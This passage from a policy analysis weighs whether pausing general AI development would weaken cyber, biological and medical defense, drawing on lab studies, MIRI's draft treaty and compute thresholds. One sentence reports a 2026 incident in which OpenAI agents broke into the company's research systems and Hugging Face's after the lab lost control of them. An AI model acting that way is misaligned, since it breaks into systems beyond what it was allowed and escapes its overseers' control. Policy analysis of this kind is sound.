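Memory errors in software come closest to meeting this assumption, because a program can run a proposed attack and detect whether the target crashes. Patches are harder to check, since a fix can pass its tests and still break something else. Checking a protein design usually takes a laboratory experiment, so a good ranking of candidates is especially valuable. In medicine there may be no such check, and without one a hospital can't make up for a weak model by asking it repeatedly.

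The cheap models AISLE tested were general ones, so none of this requires a specialized model. A specialized model has to be better than a general model of the same price and cheaper than frontier models, and training it adds to its cost. That cost is easiest to justify for small models. In the newer study by Doll and colleagues, the gain in graders' preference per unit of training computation fell about tenfold from the smallest model to the largest.

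### Weak points in the evidence

In at least seven of the table's ten rows, a company with a commercial stake in the result ran the test or paid for part of it. Microsoft stood to gain from a win for a general model, GPT-4, and IBM from a win for a specialized one, CyberPal, and each got that result. Findings that went against the testers' interests or expectations deserve more weight. Dorfner and colleagues, some of whom had helped build a medical model, found that medical models performed poorly, and OpenAI reported that Sol beat both of the company's security models at searching a repository.

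Many specialized models, including CyberPal and VulnLLM-R, were also tested against general models that were already out of date. The NYU Langone study had the opposite problem on its public benchmarks, where the clinical tools' answers were older than the general models'. Any single comparison goes out of date with the next release on either side, and Joel Selanikio, a pediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital, told Spichak that medicine lacks a framework for continued evaluation of specialized and general models against each other.

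The tests also tend to cover the part of a job that is easiest to score. In security, a model names the type of weakness in a flaw that someone else has found, and in medicine, it reads a tidy summary and picks one of several diagnoses. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes BRIDGE, an evaluation of 95 language models on 87 tasks taken from real clinical data in nine languages. Even the strongest commercial models were unreliable on tasks that resemble everyday clinical paperwork. A specialist and a general model can therefore both score above 90% on a medical exam when neither is ready for clinical work.

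## What the evidence implies for a pause on general systems

Some leaders of the companies that build general AI want it to advance more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers must slow down so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day, according to Martin's Council on Foreign Relations analysis, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

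In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation that would slow AI progress without halting it. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), they include a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Defenders would still get better models under such a law, but later. Other proposals would stop the largest training runs altogether, which could leave defenders with the general models they have now.

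### The argument that a pause would weaken defense

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Defenders will need better AI than exists now.
2. Specialized models cannot provide it unless general models keep improving.
3. A pause on general models would therefore deprive defenders of something they need.

Statements by the leading labs support parts of this argument, though the labs did not make them to oppose a pause. On the first premise, OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warns that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread within months as models around the world improve. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* predicts that AI will keep improving in fields that help both attackers and defenders.

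The labs say less about the second premise. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it wrote that the same capabilities make models dangerous in the wrong hands and invaluable for fixing software. Mythos Preview had those capabilities without special security training. GPT-5.6 Sol quickly outperformed OpenAI's tuned models, which also supports this premise. Amodei comes closest to the conclusion when he writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves it to authoritarian powers.

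OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models they urge defenders to use, but a slowdown could also serve their interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

The first premise is weaker than it looks, partly because of an example from OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. He asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check the security of his personal website. In about 15 minutes it found 13 issues, including a missing setting that would have stopped attackers from forging email in his name. It then fixed them in an hour. A small static website is an easy case, but the model he used was already on sale to anyone. He tells other organizations that the choice of tool matters less than getting capable AI to their defenders now.

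### The argument that defenders could manage

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that humanity should not build superintelligence or AI that can fully replace people. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he writes that without such systems "we may lose surprisingly little". He would rule out AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once, but allow what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of these properties.

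For security, Aguirre proposes a national program in which AI tools rewrite existing software so that people can verify that it is secure. In medicine, he would give powerful tools to human researchers instead of building artificial ones. He admits that cures would then take longer and calls this "a real cost". He would also restrict the public release of powerful models, because users can remove the safeguards from models they download.

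It is unclear which current models would count as tools. Aguirre thought tools would probably be manageable as long as they stayed comparable to the best systems of early 2025. Mythos and GPT-6 Astra are far more capable and can work alone for long periods, so a strict reading of his test might require withdrawing them. An AI that could rewrite a country's software might also fail it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction, relies on a different argument. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a treaty drafted for MIRI and explains why defensive technology can't be trusted to be enough. Some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may be cheap to carry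 out and nearly impossible to defend against. Even where defenders can win in the end, attackers may get capable AI before defenders have secured their systems, so defense must include holding attackers back.

OpenAI is worried about the same interval, which it describes in *The defender’s window is closing* as the best models' lead over open-weight ones. It recommends using that lead to find and fix flaws quickly, while MIRI would keep attackers' models from improving.

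Both sides can cite the same incident from the summer of 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the company's research systems and then into those of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Brockman uses it to show what attackers will soon be able to do. But as Martin points out, the agents belonged to a frontier lab that had lost control of them, so the incident is also evidence that general development creates some of the danger.

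### Three versions of a pause

The mildest pause would stop developers from training stronger general models but leave existing ones in use. A stricter pause would also withdraw existing general models. Either could include an exemption that lets narrow models keep advancing. In the table, a pause without this exemption stops all new training of AI models.

| Kind of specialist | Existing general models stay | Existing general models withdrawn | What a narrow exemption would add |
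|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on one field, such as BioMedLM | Stays in use but has no successor | The same | New versions |
| Open model trained further, such as Foundation-Sec-8B | Stays in use but has no successor | Goes too, if the ban covers models built on general ones | Retraining, but only on old base models |
| Tuned variant, such as GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Stays in use but gets no better base | Goes with its base | More tuning, if its base is still available |
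| Sequence model, such as ESM3 | Stays in use but has no successor | The same | New versions |
| Harness or retrieval product | Can keep improving around the same models | Loses its models | New narrow models to use as tools |

Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, with exceptions for narrow models such as DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold. Under his proposal, labs could still sell access to their existing models. He suggested that they use the pause to make those models more secure and help patch critical infrastructure.

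MIRI's draft treaty has a similar design and sets numerical thresholds for training, measured in floating-point operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³. Runs above 10²² would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. An international body could authorize larger runs for purposes such as medical technology.

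A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter for each token. By that estimate, Cisco used about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations to turn Llama into Foundation-Sec-8B, and the developers of BioMedLM used about 4.9 × 10²¹. Neither team would have needed permission. Bloomberg used about 1.7 × 10²³ for BloombergGPT, so it would have needed approval but not an exemption.

Sequence models would also have room to grow. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to reach 10²² operations, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Eris trained the protein model Proust in about 40 GPU-hours, which is less than 2% of that week's computing if the chips were similar. Several protein models also predict mutations best at 3 billion parameters or fewer, so a cap on model size would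 limit this field less than most.

Tuned variants could improve a little. For a model that uses 200 billion parameters at a time, the cap on further training would allow about 83 billion tokens of text, over 16 times what Cisco used. Reinforcement learning needs more computation because the model must generate many attempts, so the real allowance would probably be smaller. OpenAI still could not repeat the work on a better base model.

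Harnesses would face the fewest limits, because the draft's restrictions on training methods do not cover changes that leave a model's parameters alone, such as prompting. OpenAI's account of its security sprint shows how much such changes can achieve. More than 250 people used the company's latest security models to look for flaws across its systems. At first the severity ratings were too broad and reports went to the wrong teams. OpenAI rewrote the rating instructions, had agents merge duplicates, which were 37% of findings, and built isolated copies of its services where agents could test each flaw. After that testing, the false-positive rate was 0.81%. OpenAI has an interest in reporting good results, but it does not attribute these improvements to a stronger model.

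Withdrawing existing models would damage defense the most because a government could not withdraw all of them. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using open-weight models that are already public. Attackers would keep their copies of these models, while law-abiding hospitals and security teams would lose the stronger closed models.

Something close to a withdrawal has already happened. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), so American defenders lost access too.

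### Attackers in a world with a pause

Most comparisons in the earlier sections measure specialists against the newest general model, which is useful for a buyer today but is the wrong standard for judging a pause. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber lost its lead on one test when the company released Sol, a newer general model, 17 days later. If OpenAI had stopped developing general models after GPT-5.5, it would not have built Sol, and GPT-5.5-Cyber would have remained its best security model.

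During a pause, defenders need to keep up with whatever attackers have. Criminals will mostly have open-weight models, including those that exist today. A government that ignores the pause may have something better, and a thief may steal a closed model. The general models that labs would otherwise have built matter only if an attacker gets something equally good. The argument against a pause therefore needs a stronger first premise, that defenders will need better AI even when attackers' AI has stopped improving.

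### If every country complies

Suppose every country adopted limits like MIRI's at the end of 2026 and obeyed them. The best open-weight model that attackers could download would be roughly as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's attack tests. Defenders would keep closed models that are several months ahead. Open-weight developers could not close the gap by training a larger model, because MIRI's cap on training computation is far below what the leading models needed. Even gpt-oss-120B and DeepSeek-R1, two of the open models AISLE tested, took four to five times the permitted computation to train.

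A looser rule that banned only models stronger than today's best could erase the defenders' lead, because open-weight developers could keep training until they reached that level. If they still trail by the four to seven months that AISI measured in July, they would catch up by about the middle of 2027.

Attackers could still improve during the pause by building better harnesses, since AISLE's argument that the system matters more than the model applies to them as well. But defenders can give their agents direct access to their own source code, which OpenAI counts as a structural advantage. Defenders can also fix a flaw permanently, which forces attackers to keep finding new ones.

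If the May and November counts of patched open-source flaws are comparable, maintainers were fixing about 100 of the flaws reported by Anthropic per month. At that rate, fixing the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years. During a pause, defenders could work through that list while the best models available for attacks stayed the same. Without a pause, each new general model would add flaws to the list and give attackers new ways to exploit the old ones, although it might also write patches faster.

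In this scenario, defenders mainly need more people and better harnesses, which a pause would not prevent. But they would lose some future benefits. Brockman says OpenAI is starting to train models to write "superhumanly secure code" and expects their mathematical skill to help prove that software is secure. Better general models would probably speed up both efforts, so the loss could be considerable over a long pause.

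### If some developers carry on

In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up. If the US and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they thought another country's developers would probably catch up in a couple of years. Amodei seems to share the concern about other countries catching up, since Digital Journal's *Anthropic boss backs global AI pause if China included* (2026) reports that he would support a pause only if China took part.

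Suppose defenders' models start five months ahead of attackers' and then stop improving. If attackers' models improve at a fraction *r* of the normal pace, they catch up after 5/*r* months. The last column of the table assumes that better harnesses and tuning give defenders a gain equal to another three months of general progress.

| Pace of attackers' models | Time to catch up | With three extra months of progress |
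|---|---|---|
| Normal, as if only the US had stopped | 5 months | 8 months |
| A quarter of normal, as in a small secret project | 20 months | 32 months |
| No progress | Never | Never |

The three-month figure is a guess. On ExploitGym, security training improved Sol and Astra each by less than the difference between the two models, so tuning alone might help less than one general release. A harness can add more, but attackers can copy most of its methods. Specialization could therefore delay the crossover, but it probably could not make up for a rival's continued improvement at the normal pace.

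At 100 patches a month, maintainers would fix about 500 of the flaws in Anthropic's backlog in five months and 2,000 in 20 months. If only the US paused, most of the backlog would still be unpatched when attackers caught up. The argument against a pause is much stronger in this case, because defenders would need better AI than they had.

Who can get the stronger models also matters. If a Chinese company continued to publish its models' weights, defenders could download them and use them in their own harnesses. The defenders would lose their lead but not fall behind, unless their own governments banned the models. If a state kept its new models secret, only the attackers would have them.

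Much of the outcome would therefore depend on enforcement. Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink, told the DealBook panel that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". MIRI would focus enforcement on hardware instead, requiring anyone who owns more than 16 H100s or their equivalent to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A hidden cluster below that size would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

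But a fixed limit gets weaker if training methods improve. Research cited by Scher and colleagues found that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If that continued for three years, a run at the legal limit would produce a model as good as one that takes about 27 times as much computation today. The draft would therefore also ban research on better training methods, though such research would be harder to police than chips.

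### Whether security training can stay narrow

An exemption for narrow models assumes that regulators can tell which models are narrow. In security, the line between narrow and general models may not be clear. An agent that searches a program for flaws has to understand unfamiliar code, run it, and recover from mistakes over many hours. A general programming agent needs the same skills. Training that improves these skills could make the model better at all kinds of coding, including coding for AI research, which a pause is meant to slow.

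The published evidence mostly shows transfer in the other direction, from coding to security. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), scores on hacking exercises rose from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% three months later for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model designed for coding. Coding practice probably accounts for part of the increase, though OpenAI may also have added security training. If the two skills overlap this much, security training could plausibly improve coding as well.

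Results from small security models suggest less danger, since Cisco's model became slightly worse at general knowledge and IBM's wrote insecure code more often than comparable general models. But their developers trained them mainly on text, questions and answers. Rewarding a frontier model for completing long security tasks is a different kind of training, so the small models' results are weak evidence of its effects. Testing GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber on ordinary programming would be a better check.

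MIRI's draft would allow research on specific applications if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". A model that only judges whether a single function is flawed should qualify easily. For a security agent, regulators could limit the computation and test the model on unrelated coding tasks before and after training. If the model's scores rose noticeably, regulators could treat the work as general development. This would catch some violations, but a developer would have an incentive to choose tests that hid the improvement.

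Defenders could also get more from existing models without making them more skilled. During a pause, developers could still loosen refusal rules for vetted defenders, which was the main change in OpenAI's May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. Harnesses also avoid most of the problem, since they leave the model unchanged.

### Biology

Biological defense has to address natural pathogens as well as human attackers. Influenza would keep evolving under any treaty, so vaccine developers would still need better predictions even if attackers' models never improved. A pause that also stopped sequence models would hold back this work, because those models are still weak on viruses.

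A pause that exempted narrow models would set back defensive work much less, since existing general models could run each new protein model. Some delays, such as the time it takes to manufacture a vaccine, would remain whichever models were available.

The case for pausing general models as a protective measure is stronger in biology than in security. A general model can guide someone who lacks the training to use a protein model, and society cannot patch people the way a company patches software. Martin mentions a report by Anthropic that users in unnamed countries had tried to use Claude for research that could help build biological weapons. Anthropic could watch for this because it runs Claude itself. Nobody can monitor an open-weight model in the same way, so preventing stronger ones from appearing would be more valuable in biology than in security.

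However, the exemption has its own risks, because a tool that designs vaccine proteins may also help someone design harmful ones. The test for narrow research in MIRI's draft is whether it brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, so a dangerous protein model could pass. Governments would need separate rules on who may use such tools, perhaps with vetting like OpenAI's for GPT-Rosalind.

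Noncompliance with a pause would also be more serious in biology than in software security. A software team can often recover from a successful attack and fix the flaw, but a single engineered outbreak could kill many people before a vaccine was ready. A somewhat better defensive model would do little to offset that harm.

### Medicine

The argument against a pause is strongest in medicine, because there is no attacker to hold back and the relevant comparison is with the care patients would have received if general models had kept improving. General models have outperformed medical ones in many of the tests, and much of the improvement in Microsoft's diagnostic system came from better underlying models.

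Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He mentions that his father died of a disease for which researchers found a cure a few years later. Aguirre argues that humanity can still enjoy benefits like these if it waits until advanced AI is safe. That is true of humanity as a whole, but patients who die during the wait would not benefit. Whether the delay is worth it depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, and comparisons of medical models cannot settle that.

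An exemption would help medicine less than it would help protein research. Google could train another MedGemma from an existing base, but the last one was well behind the best general model even after medical training. MIRI's draft would let regulators approve a medical training run above the normal limit. But a language model large enough to benefit from that approval would probably be good at many other things too, so approving it could defeat the purpose of the pause.

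During a pause, hospitals could still improve a lot with existing models. They could build better retrieval systems, test the models they already have on real clinical work, and find out whether any of them improve patients' health. Hendrycks says that frontier labs other than Google have assigned few people to healthcare, in some cases one or none, because most of their revenue comes from coding. A pause might free some of their staff for medical work, though his proposal would not require labs to reassign them.
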